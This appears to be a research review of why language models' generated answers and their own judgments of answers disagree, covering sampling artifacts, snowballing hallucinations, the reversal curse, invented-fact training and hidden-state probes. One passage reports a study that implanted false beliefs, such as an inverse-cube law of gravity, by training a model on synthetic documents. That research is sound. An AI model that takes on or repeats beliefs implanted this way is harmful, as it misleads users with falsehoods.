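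Another problem is that Trouche and colleagues excluded from the main analysis the participants who said they had noticed the switch, about half of the total (53% in the first experiment and 46% in the second). Participants who had answered correctly were more likely to notice than those who hadn't (64% to 41% and 61% to 30% in the two experiments). Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* therefore raises the possibility that some of the remaining participants weren't paying much attention. Inattention alone wouldn't make people reject bad arguments more often than good ones, but the results describe only about half of the sample, and that half had answered correctly less often.

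### What a fair comparison with models would need

People show gaps in both directions, so a gap alone can't show that a model lacks understanding. A child who says "fis" knows what a fish is called, and an adult who says "that I don't know what it means" knows English. Mancoridis and colleagues need stronger evidence for their claim that models hold conflicting notions of one concept, such as evidence that the conflicts are larger than people's, occur on items that wouldn't trouble people, or persist when the model has a chance to notice them.

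The published figures don't show whether the gap is larger in people or in language models. GPT-4o disagreed with itself on 32% of its own examples and non-examples, and Trouche's participants rejected 56% of their own arguments. These rates aren't comparable, because the false reminder pushed people towards another answer and most of them had got the problems wrong. Tulving and Thomson likewise chose word pairs that would make recognition hard. Psychologists often look for the conditions under which a gap appears, whereas a benchmark usually reports an average over many items.

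The kind of item that produces the gap is more informative. The human gaps come from missing cues, immature speech, awkward syntax and difficult logic. An adult might carelessly reject 7+8=15, but we would expect her to correct herself on a second look. If a model keeps making such errors in one role, generating or judging, on material it handles easily in the other, the comparison with human lapses becomes less convincing.

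Noticing errors is the hardest ability to compare between models and people, because the usual tests put them in different positions. A person normally remembers writing an answer, so she may defend it out of loyalty or confirm it without checking. A model that sees its answer in a new prompt has no record of writing it, which puts it in a similar position to the participants whom Trouche and colleagues deceived. If its verdicts differ from those of people who know they are judging their own work, the difference could come from that knowledge, from ability, or from both.

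Few studies have had both people and models generate answers and then judge them, and even West and colleagues didn't have the same people do both. A better study would have people write answers and judge them some weeks later, mixed with other people's answers and without names. Models would do the same in separate prompts, and one group of raters would assess all the answers by the same standard. People and models would then retry every item on which they had contradicted themselves, to show how often each corrects the error and how often each makes a different one.

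## Experiments on sampling, decoding and question wording

A contradiction that disappears on a second try may come from how researchers sampled the answer. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. A researcher samples an answer at random from these probabilities, then asks the model whether that answer is correct and takes the more likely of "Yes" and "No". Even if the model assigns the same probabilities when judging, it will always accept the right answer and reject the wrong one, so it will reject 40% of its own samples.

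Greedy decoding removes this gap when the right answer has probability 0.6, because the model then always gives that answer. If the wrong answer has probability 0.6 instead, and the validator still accepts only the right one, greedy decoding makes the model wrong every time and the gap remains. Majority voting, which draws several answers and keeps the most common, has the same effect more gradually.

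| Share of answers that the validator rejects | Right answer has 0.6 | Wrong answer has 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 40% | 60% |
| Majority of 5 samples | 32% | 68% |
| Majority of 25 samples | 15% | 85% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |

Long solutions can also make a model look worse at generating than at judging. If a model gets each of 200 steps right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole solution right only about 13% of the time. A validator that judges single steps with the same 99% accuracy will look far more capable if a researcher scores the generator on whole solutions. Greedy decoding helps only if the right step is always the most likely one and the 1% of errors come from sampling.

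The independence assumption can fail in several ways. Errors may cluster on hard problems. A model that makes no mistakes on nine problems in ten, and gets 90% of the steps right on the tenth, also averages 99% per step, yet it solves 90% of the problems. An early error may also cause later ones. The later errors lower the average accuracy per step but not the chance of a flawless solution, since the first error has already ruled that out. Raising the average to the 200th power then underestimates that chance. If accuracy declines with length even before any error, measuring it only on early steps leads to an overestimate.

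*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that errors cause further errors on long tasks made of very simple steps, such as looking up a number and adding it to a running total. Telling a model to check itself didn't fully solve the problem. For Gemma 3 12B, majority voting barely helped, but hiding older steps and the mistakes in them helped a lot. Voting can't do much once earlier mistakes have made a wrong answer the most likely one.

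### Changing the temperature

Random sampling causes some failures. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) measured how often tree-structured expressions survived a round trip through text with Microsoft's Phi-4. The success rate was 35.7% with greedy decoding, 30.7% at a temperature of 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0. It fell most for expressions five levels deep, from 34.6% to 12.7%, and stayed between 53% and 63% for those two levels deep. This fits the length effect if deeper expressions take more steps. But 64% of the round trips failed even with greedy decoding, so sampling explains only about a quarter of the failures at temperature 1.0.

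Stronger models seem less sensitive to temperature. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), where models write programs that build three-dimensional objects, the quality of Gemini 3 Flash's and Pro's results did not differ detectably between temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0, and fell clearly only at 2.0. But average quality can stay level while a model succeeds on different items each time. Because a generator–validator gap depends on individual items, researchers need to sample each item repeatedly.

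Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical output. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes a rerun of experiments at temperature 0 to exclude sampling effects. The main result held, but some variation remained because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run.

### Errors that models commit to early

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied a disagreement between generation and judgment that greedy decoding doesn't remove. In one example, GPT-4 said that 9791 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 751, but that product is 9763. In a new session, the model correctly said that 9791 isn't divisible by 13.

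Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions, 500 each on whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of one-way flights connects two cities. ChatGPT began with "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time and GPT-4 96% of the time. Whenever a model was wrong, it went on to justify its answer, and the researchers then asked it separately about the claims in that justification. The percentages below come from their counts.

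| | Primes | Senators | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to every question | Yes | No | No |
| ChatGPT: wrong answers | 68% | 31% | 82% |
| ChatGPT: false justifications it identified separately | 37% | 64% | 97% |
| ChatGPT: wrong answers when told to think step by step | 0.4% | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-4: wrong answers | 75% | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-4: false justifications it identified separately | 93% | 74% | 94% |
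| GPT-4: wrong answers when told to think step by step | 7% | 0% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT identified an average of 67% of false justifications and GPT-4 identified 87%. They attribute the errors to the model having to choose its first word before it has done any work on the problem. That word stays in the context, and the model continues in a way that fits it. For example, 9791 is prime, so once a reply has denied this, any factorization it gives is false, and the model can be truthful only by retracting its first word. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 changed the average rates by only about two percentage points.

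Telling the models to think step by step reduced the average error rate from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Most of the wrong answers therefore came from answering before reasoning. But GPT-4 could separately identify the false claims in 55 of its 58 remaining errors, so its judgments still disagreed with what it generated.

A weakness of the experiment is that every question of a given kind has the same correct answer. Most numbers aren't prime, so a model that always replied "not prime" would do well on ordinary numbers but get all of the experiment's 500 primes wrong. GPT-4 did worse than a coin toss on all three kinds of question, which looks more like a habit than like guessing. The follow-up questions about primes have the same problem. They ask whether a prime is divisible by some smaller factor, so a validator that always said "No" would score 100%. A habit of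 saying "No" can't explain ChatGPT's 37%, and it is a less natural explanation for the flights, where GPT-4 first said "Yes" and later "No". Adding composite numbers and true factors would show whether the models were answering out of habit.

Checking a single factor is much easier than establishing that a number is prime. The results show that GPT-4 wrote claims it would reject elsewhere, but not that it knew the right answer when it wrote them.

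A new session also removes the model's commitment to its earlier output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) isolates this factor by presenting the same error either as the model's own output or as someone else's. Models often corrected the error only when it was presented as someone else's. This blind spot measured 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% across fourteen open models, and that appending "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. These models could evidently correct errors while generating, but usually didn't start to without that cue.

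### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which has solved part of the problem because they no longer have to commit to an answer with their first word. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that, in the experiments with lookups and running totals, past errors caused new ones in Qwen3 models of every size, but the effect disappeared when the models reasoned first.

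But a model can also commit to a belief early in its reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs. The models tended to form a wrong belief in the first few steps, for example by misreading the screen. They questioned it at least once in 89.4% of attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%, and they often invented evidence to defend it. These appear to be failed attempts, in which case the 7.5% leaves out any attempt where a model dropped a wrong belief and then solved the puzzle. The figures also don't show whether the models would have rejected the belief in a separate session, which Zhang and colleagues did check.

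Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on the kind of error. In *HalluWorld* (2026), reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors about what it had observed from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised its errors about what would happen next from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The suggested reason is that a model can check what it observed by rereading the context, but has more room to invent plausible steps when it makes a prediction. Reasoning can also lead to errors when a model lacks the facts it needs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a question that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, declined to answer after brief reasoning. After longer reasoning, it confidently gave a wrong answer.

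*Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the late steps of faulty reasoning tend to draw on earlier faulty steps, which is one possible mechanism. Zhang and colleagues described a similar pattern, but here the model commits to an error during its reasoning.

Researchers can also mistake the effect of a length limit for a benefit of reasoning. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash, where the model has to realize that the car needs to get there too. When the model reasoned first, the share of replies that committed to the wrong answer initially appeared to be as low as 45% in some conditions. But 31 replies had hit the length limit before giving an answer. With a higher limit, the apparent benefit disappeared, and the wrong-answer rates were 85% to 100%.

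### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

The wording of a question can create a gap between judgment and generation even without sampling. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared two ways of testing six models' linguistic knowledge. The direct way is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The other is to quote that phrase in a prompt and ask the model what word is likely to come next.

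Four experiments compared measuring a model's probabilities directly with asking the model in a prompt. The tasks were predicting a word, choosing between two words, judging a single sentence and choosing between two sentences. Direct measurement was nearly always at least as accurate as asking, and the two methods agreed less as the task and the wording moved further from plain word prediction. The single-sentence test wasn't quite fair, because direct measurement compared two sentences while the prompt showed only one. When the prompt showed both, all the models that had done better than chance improved, but direct measurement was still generally more accurate.

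Hu and Frank then asked whether extra task demands hurt weaker models more. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), and one of them at ten stages of its training. Two of their tests compared writing an answer with choosing one from a list. One of these used problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, not $3. The other two tests compared direct measurement with asking the model. The difference between the easier and the harder method generally shrank as models grew, and this trend was statistically significant in every test except the one with tempting wrong answers.

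Models doing better at choosing answers than at writing them is weaker evidence of hidden ability than it looks, because a guess is right half the time when choosing between two answers but almost never when writing one. Hu and Frank measure the gap in log-odds, where 50% is 0 and 1% is −4.6, so a model that only guessed would have a large gap. That gap would shrink as the model learned to solve the problems, whether or not it had any hidden ability. Their grammar test avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% under both methods. The gap shrank there too, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.046).

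Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Direct measurement was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, and asking the model was more accurate for larger ones. Both methods were accurate overall, but their chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.25. If each method were right 90% of the time, independent errors would produce 82% agreement, and a score of 0.25 would correspond to about 86%. When one method was wrong, the other would then also be wrong about a third of the time, compared with 10% if the errors were independent.

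Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's verdicts match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as one trained the same way from a different random start. They found no such advantage. This counts against the idea that a verdict is a noisy readout of the model's own generation probabilities, though they acknowledge that another setting or a larger model might give different results.

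The newest comparison also suggests that direct measurement can miss some of what a model knows. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 models on emphasis. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Every model scored above chance under direct measurement. But when asked to choose between two such replies, the largest Gemma 4 model was right up to 95.3% of the time, far above its score under direct measurement.

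Pasternak suggests that models rarely add emphasis unprompted, so the probabilities of such sentences are a poor guide. To test this, he replaced the capitals with random strings of symbols, which models are even less likely to write. Accuracy fell more under direct measurement than when models chose between two sentences, and choosing was significantly better than direct measurement in twelve cases, up from five. As with surface form competition, a low probability here doesn't mean the answer is bad.

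Yes-or-no questions about single sentences did worst, even though the scoring compared the verdicts on the two sentences in each pair to cancel any bias toward endorsing sentences. Pasternak couldn't rule out bad prompt wording as the cause. He proposes that the probabilities test something like production and the prompts test something like comprehension, so neither is the single correct measure.

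### First tokens and written answers

Many studies read a model's verdict from the probabilities of the first token, without letting it finish its reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether the option with the most probable letter matches the option the model then chooses in its written reply. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the two differed on 66.2% of opinion questions and 51.4% of exam questions, even with greedy decoding. For the largest Llama 2 model, they still differed on about 13% of each.

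The models often began with "Sure" or refused to answer, so the relative probabilities of the answer letters as first tokens were a poor guide to what they would write. When a sample question in the prompt had the answer "C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, but the written answers were spread more evenly. On the exam questions, the smallest model scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% by first tokens. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found written answers less sensitive than first-token answers to changes in the prompt, except where the two matched.

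Comparing a model's written answers with verdicts read from its first token could show a disagreement even when its written verdicts would have matched those answers. Song and colleagues reduce this risk by ending each prompt with "My answer is", which makes the next token more likely to be the answer.

### Gaps that remain under matched conditions

Greedy decoding eliminates the disagreement when the right answer is already the most likely one. Letting a model reason first removes most of the errors that Zhang and colleagues found. The disadvantage of asking a model rather than measuring directly shrinks or reverses in larger models. These differences reflect what a model can show under particular conditions, and a study that ignores them will overstate how much the model's answers and judgments conflict.

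Other gaps remain. Rodriguez and colleagues compare probabilities directly, so sampling can't affect their results, and on a test of synonyms Gemma-2-2B's two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.58. Word frequency explains part of this shortfall, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it. Song and colleagues found only modest agreement beyond chance between methods that both worked well, which fits separate competences better than a single competence and a faulty test. GPT-4 rejected false claims that it had written after reasoning, which looks more like a judgment that doesn't control what the model writes. But it rejected them in a new session, so this doesn't prove that the judgment was available as it wrote.

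To exclude an artifact, a study needs the following controls.

| Possible artifact | Control |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Use greedy decoding in both roles, then repeat each item with sampling |
| Different lengths | Compare single steps with single steps, or whole solutions with whole solutions |
| Guessing | Correct for the number of options in each role |
| A habit of giving one reply | Include questions with opposite answers and both true and false claims, and swap the order of options |
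| Clues in the answers themselves | Repeat the test without the question or context |
| First tokens that don't match the reply | Score the full written answer and the full written verdict |
| Unequal room to reason | Give both roles the same space, and rerun any reply that runs out of it |
| Different context | Have the model judge the claim alone and again after the text that led up to it |
| An unlucky wording | Use several wordings in each role |

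A study that passes all of these checks should also compare the model's verdicts with the answers of a similar model. If the verdicts match the other model's answers as well as they match the model's own, the agreement may only reflect that the same questions are easy for both models.

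## Training experiments on when a fact can be recognized and produced

The gaps that sampling and wording don't explain may depend on how often a fact appeared in training and what the model was trained on afterwards. Outsiders can't check this for real facts in the leading models, because the companies that train them rarely publish their training text. Even with the text, it is hard to count how often a fact appears, because it can be worded in many ways. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated such counts for OLMo, a model with public training text, and found that frequency strongly predicted recall. But often-repeated facts also tend to be connected to many other things a model has learned, so this correlation can't isolate the effect of repetition.

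Davidson and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias). With the help of other models, they wrote ten training sentences for each fact. They then trained eight open models on the sentences: a smaller version (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger version (11 to 14 billion) of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2. After every epoch (one pass through the sentences), they tested what the model could produce, accept and reject. The models never trained on the test questions and reasoned before answering.

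### One invented fact in three phases

One of the facts is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The researchers test whether a model can produce the fact by asking what cures the disease. They test whether it accepts the correct answer by showing the same question with the answer "Hoibalbali" and asking for a verdict. They test whether it rejects a wrong answer by showing "Hoibalbali" as the cure for malaria. For each answer, they ask once whether it is correct and once whether it is incorrect, so a model that always replies "True" gets only half the verdicts right.

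At first a model can neither name the drug nor recognize it. After some training it typically accepts Hoibalbali as the cure but can't yet name it, and after more training it can do both. Verification came before generation in all eight models and in nearly every category, and at some points it was well above chance while generation was near zero. The gap between the two never closed in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, didn't reveal the gap and could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

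The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon could no longer name Hoibalbali. The accuracy of their judgments fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher level, especially in larger models and in those that had trained for up to 12 extra epochs on the invented facts.

In a separate experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the answer. Suppose "Veltamor" (a name made up here) replaces "Hoibalbali" as the cure in all ten sentences. After training on these, a model answers "Veltamor" and almost never "Hoibalbali", but it accepts both when asked to judge them. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. They point out that no training sentence stated that the old answer had become wrong, and that real news reports seldom do so either.

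Other ways of updating a model also remove most of the old answers from its output. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), a small Qwen 3 model still gave the outdated answer to between 1% and 10% of reworded questions in one dataset, depending on the update method.

Accepting both answers isn't always a mistake. One of the original training sentences begins "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is", and a disease can have two cures. The consistent agent that Rodriguez and colleagues describe could believe that both drugs work and always name the one it had read about most recently. The same behaviour would be a contradiction for a fact with only one possible answer, such as the year someone died. Separate results for these two cases would show how much of the multi-verse state is an error.

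The rejection test is also too easy. Its wrong pairings all involve something real, such as malaria, and a model can reject Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria before it has read any training sentences. Davidson and colleagues chose real diseases because they thought that asking whether an imaginary drug cures an imaginary disease has no definite answer. The models may therefore have learned something looser, such as that odd-sounding drugs cure odd-sounding diseases. They would then accept Hoibalbali before they could name it, keep accepting it after they forgot the name, and accept both the old and the new drug. Swapping the answers to two invented facts of the same kind would test this, because the model would have to know which drug belongs to which disease.

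### Two thresholds from one set of probabilities

An earlier experiment used harder wrong answers and also found that models could recognize material before they could produce it. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained 19 models on 600 sentences from blog posts that were too recent for the models to have seen before. A model passed the recognition test if it gave a studied sentence a higher probability than an unfamiliar one. In the hardest version, the two sentences differed by a single word, such as "obligation" and "duty". Most models recognized nearly all the sentences after seeing them once, but they needed to see them about three times to complete them almost perfectly from the first half with greedy decoding. When the models were trained further on news text, recall dropped sharply within the first ten updates, while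 recognition declined much less.

Here both scores come from the same probabilities, so the difference doesn't require two kinds of memory. Suppose one reading raises the probability of the right word in a sentence from 1% to 10%, while a more common word has 30% and the wrong word in the recognition test has 2%. The model now recognizes the sentence because the right word is more likely than the wrong one, but greedy decoding still produces the common word. A few more readings might raise the right word to 40%, so that the model produces it too. If later training lowers it to 10% again, the model still recognizes the sentence but no longer produces the right word.

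This doesn't fully explain the results for Hoibalbali, because those models had to state a verdict, and Song and colleagues found that a stated verdict needn't reflect a model's own probabilities. But it means that a difference in when two abilities appear, or in how fast they fade, can't by itself show that a model stores them separately.

### Share prices, game scores and lottery numbers

To see whether large commercial models behave similarly, Davidson and colleagues used real facts that probably differ in how often people write about them. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They also had the models judge the true values and slightly altered ones. The models could neither produce nor judge the oldest and most obscure facts. They could judge a middle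 group much better than they could produce it, and they could do both for recent, well-covered facts. Index values reached this last stage earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it.

On NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Its average accuracy as a judge was therefore 84%, or 68% when corrected for guessing, which is still clearly better than the 50% it achieved when producing scores.

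The averages over all three kinds of fact look different. The last column below applies the same correction to the published figures.

| Model | Right values produced | Right values accepted | Wrong values rejected | Judging accuracy | Judging, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 0.26 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | −0.22 |
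| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 0.34 |

GPT 5.4 appears to judge 28 percentage points better than it produces, but the correction reduces this gap to one point. For five of the six models, the two corrected scores are within 0.04 of each other. Davidson and colleagues also report a wider gap in smaller models, which developers train partly to imitate larger ones. This difference also disappears with the correction, because it arises mainly from guessing, which keeps the judging score near 50% while the production score can fall to zero. If models judge better than they produce on basketball games from 2013 but do equally well at both on average, they must judge worse than they produce on some other facts.

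The same correction doesn't remove the gap in the experiments with invented facts, where models judged answers with accuracy well above chance before they could produce them. But it does make the results from commercial models weaker evidence that models are generally better at judging answers than producing them.

Other differences between the tasks complicate the comparison. The GPT models and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes refused to produce a value, but no model refused to judge one. A model that remembers only one team's score can reject many wrong results but can't produce the right one. The researchers also used each fact's topic and date to infer how well the training text covered it, instead of measuring the coverage.

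They also looked for the multi-verse state in the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They asked whether a song had held a certain position in a certain week when it had held that position a few weeks earlier or later. Both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rejected these songs less often than random ones from the top ten. For GPT 5.4, the effect would reduce a rejection rate of 80% to about 70%. It was strongest for songs that had held the position one week earlier or later.

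This looks more like confusion between dates than a failed update. A new weekly chart doesn't make the previous one false, and Gemini 3 Flash was about as likely to be misled by later weeks as by earlier ones. However, GPT 5.4 was misled more often by songs from earlier weeks, as we would expect if old answers linger.

### Facts learned in one direction

Whether a model can produce a fact can depend on the order in which the training text states it, as well as how often. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities that gave the description before the name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. They call this failure to learn "B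 is A" from "A is B" the reversal curse.

In the opposite experiment, where names came before descriptions in training, the right name was no more probable after its description than a random name. This rules out a weak memory that falls just short of being produced. The models could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so they did understand that the two statements are equivalent. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes what the model predicts after A but doesn't require a change in what it predicts after B.

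The researchers found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given one of those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name Tom Cruise when asked who her son is. The training text probably mentions celebrities before their parents more often than the reverse, though the researchers couldn't check this.

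All these tests required the model to produce an answer. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) added multiple-choice questions and tested six open models on invented celebrities. The results below are for questions that give a description and ask for the name. The researchers scored free answers by how many of the right words they contained.

| Order in the training sentences | Producing the name | Choosing the name from four |
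|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

The first row resembles the early stage of learning about Hoibalbali, because the models recognize names they can't produce. In the second row, they produce names almost perfectly but choose among them no better than chance (25%). Recognition therefore doesn't always need less training than production.

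The direction in which a model learned a fact can explain both rows. When Lin, Fu and colleagues had models write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models nearly always started from a name in the question or the options. If they had learned what follows each name, they could find the option that matched the description. If they had learned only what follows each description, starting from the names didn't help. One model that had learned about Uriah Hawthorne in this second way wrongly wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies", and chose him. A model can therefore recognize a fact without being able to produce it, or produce it without being able to recognize it, even if it has only one memory of the fact, which it can use in one direction.

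Newer models still show a milder form of the reversal curse. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original passage. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was easier for nine models and no harder for the rest. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models know the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. But a model that knows only one direction could also answer correctly by checking each option in that direction.

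Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap between directions from about nine points to two. In the natural experiment by Davidson and colleagues, more reasoning left production almost unchanged. The results may differ because Davidson and colleagues compared low with medium reasoning effort, whereas Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with none. It may also be easier to recover a band's name by reasoning than an exact share price.

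Changing the training can largely remove the reversal curse. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models that had seen facts in both orders answered questions in both directions almost equally well. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). If changing the word order of the training text can close a gap between recognizing and producing a fact, that gap is weak evidence that the two rely on different parts of the model.

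### Facts that fit with other knowledge

The invented cures and celebrities have little connection to anything else a model knows, so exposure is easy to control but there is almost nothing to reason about. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims that conflict with other knowledge by training Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of documents that treated each claim as true. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify the error when asked to find what was false in a text that stated it. When the falsehoods were less blatant, the models usually found nothing wrong.

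The model's judgment of the false law of gravity probably depended on all the correct physics it had read, rather than on how often it had seen that law. Counting how often a model has seen a claim like this therefore won't predict whether the model accepts it. Such counts are even less useful for proofs, which a model has to follow step by step, and for moral judgments, which don't have one stored answer. The experiments with invented facts support the view that recognizing and producing a fact can require different amounts of training, but they don't measure how much training a model needs to judge an argument or a moral choice.

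## Measurements of hidden states and answer probabilities

A model that states the wrong judgment, or none, may still have computed the right one. With open models, researchers can look for it in the activations, the numbers that make up the hidden state, using a small classifier called a probe. They run many answers through the model, label each as right or wrong, and record the activations h at some token. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

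score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

comes out near 1 for right answers and near 0 for wrong ones. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe also works on answers outside its training set, the activations must contain information that goes along with being right.

Even if information can be read from a model's hidden states, the model may not use it. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't rely on her bones to say how old she is.

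### Asking a model how likely it is to be right

Researchers can also get a graded judgment without a probe. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled an answer from a model, showed it to the same model in a new prompt, and asked whether it was "(A) True" or "(B) False". They call the probability of "(A)" P(True), which expresses the validator's judgment as a number. Their results come from models that are now old, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters.

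P(True) was meant to be calibrated, so that answers rated 70% likely to be right are right 70% of the time. But if 60% of answers are right, a validator that rates every answer at 60% is perfectly calibrated, even though its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of how well scores do this is the AUC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

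The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on answers that people had written, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. It was poorly calibrated on its own samples, for which P(True) mostly stayed near 50%. Worked examples in the prompt improved calibration but helped less in separating right answers from wrong ones. Models of every size also judged answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones, perhaps because a capable model's mistakes are more plausible.

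Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them helped considerably on short answers. For the question "Who was the third US president?", the list might include Thomas Jefferson twice and three other names once each, and the model could count how often each name appears. Counting would explain why the method helped less with computer programs and worked mathematics, where two samples are rarely identical. It would also mean the list gave the validator information about the generator's probabilities that it otherwise lacked, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that verdicts aren't a readout of those probabilities.

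Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The AUC was 0.86 on trivia. After training only on trivia, it was 0.93 on arithmetic but 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage. Because the training changed the whole model, these results show that models can learn to make such predictions, but not that they already made them before training. A model can also predict its success well without knowing the answer. If it picks a number at random when asked for a composite number up to 100, it will be right about three times in four, so 75% is a good prediction even if the model can't tell which numbers are composite.

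### Right answers that a probe ranks first

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared probes with scores computed from a model's output. Earlier researchers had usually probed the last token of a reply. Orgad and colleagues found a stronger signal at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUCs for detecting a model's own errors, using the best version of each output score.

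| Model and questions | Scores of the answer's tokens | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, pronouns that invite gender stereotypes | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, pronouns that invite gender stereotypes | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

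These figures compare answers to different questions, so a probe could do well by recognizing hard questions. For example, a model that follows stereotypes makes mistakes mainly on sentences that contradict them, and a probe might only need to recognize those sentences.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether a model's internal judgment really conflicts with its output by using the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. If the model already preferred the answers that the probe scores highest, the choice would make no difference. Accuracy rose on all three sets of questions, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories. But the largest gains came on questions that they had grouped by the model's lack of preference for the right answer. On such questions, almost any selector with some skill will beat the model's usual answer.

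Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give a formal definition. For each question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and measure knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activations gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities. The output scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The internal score came from a probe that reads the hidden state after the model has processed both the question and the answer. A hard question can't raise K, because K only compares answers to the same question.

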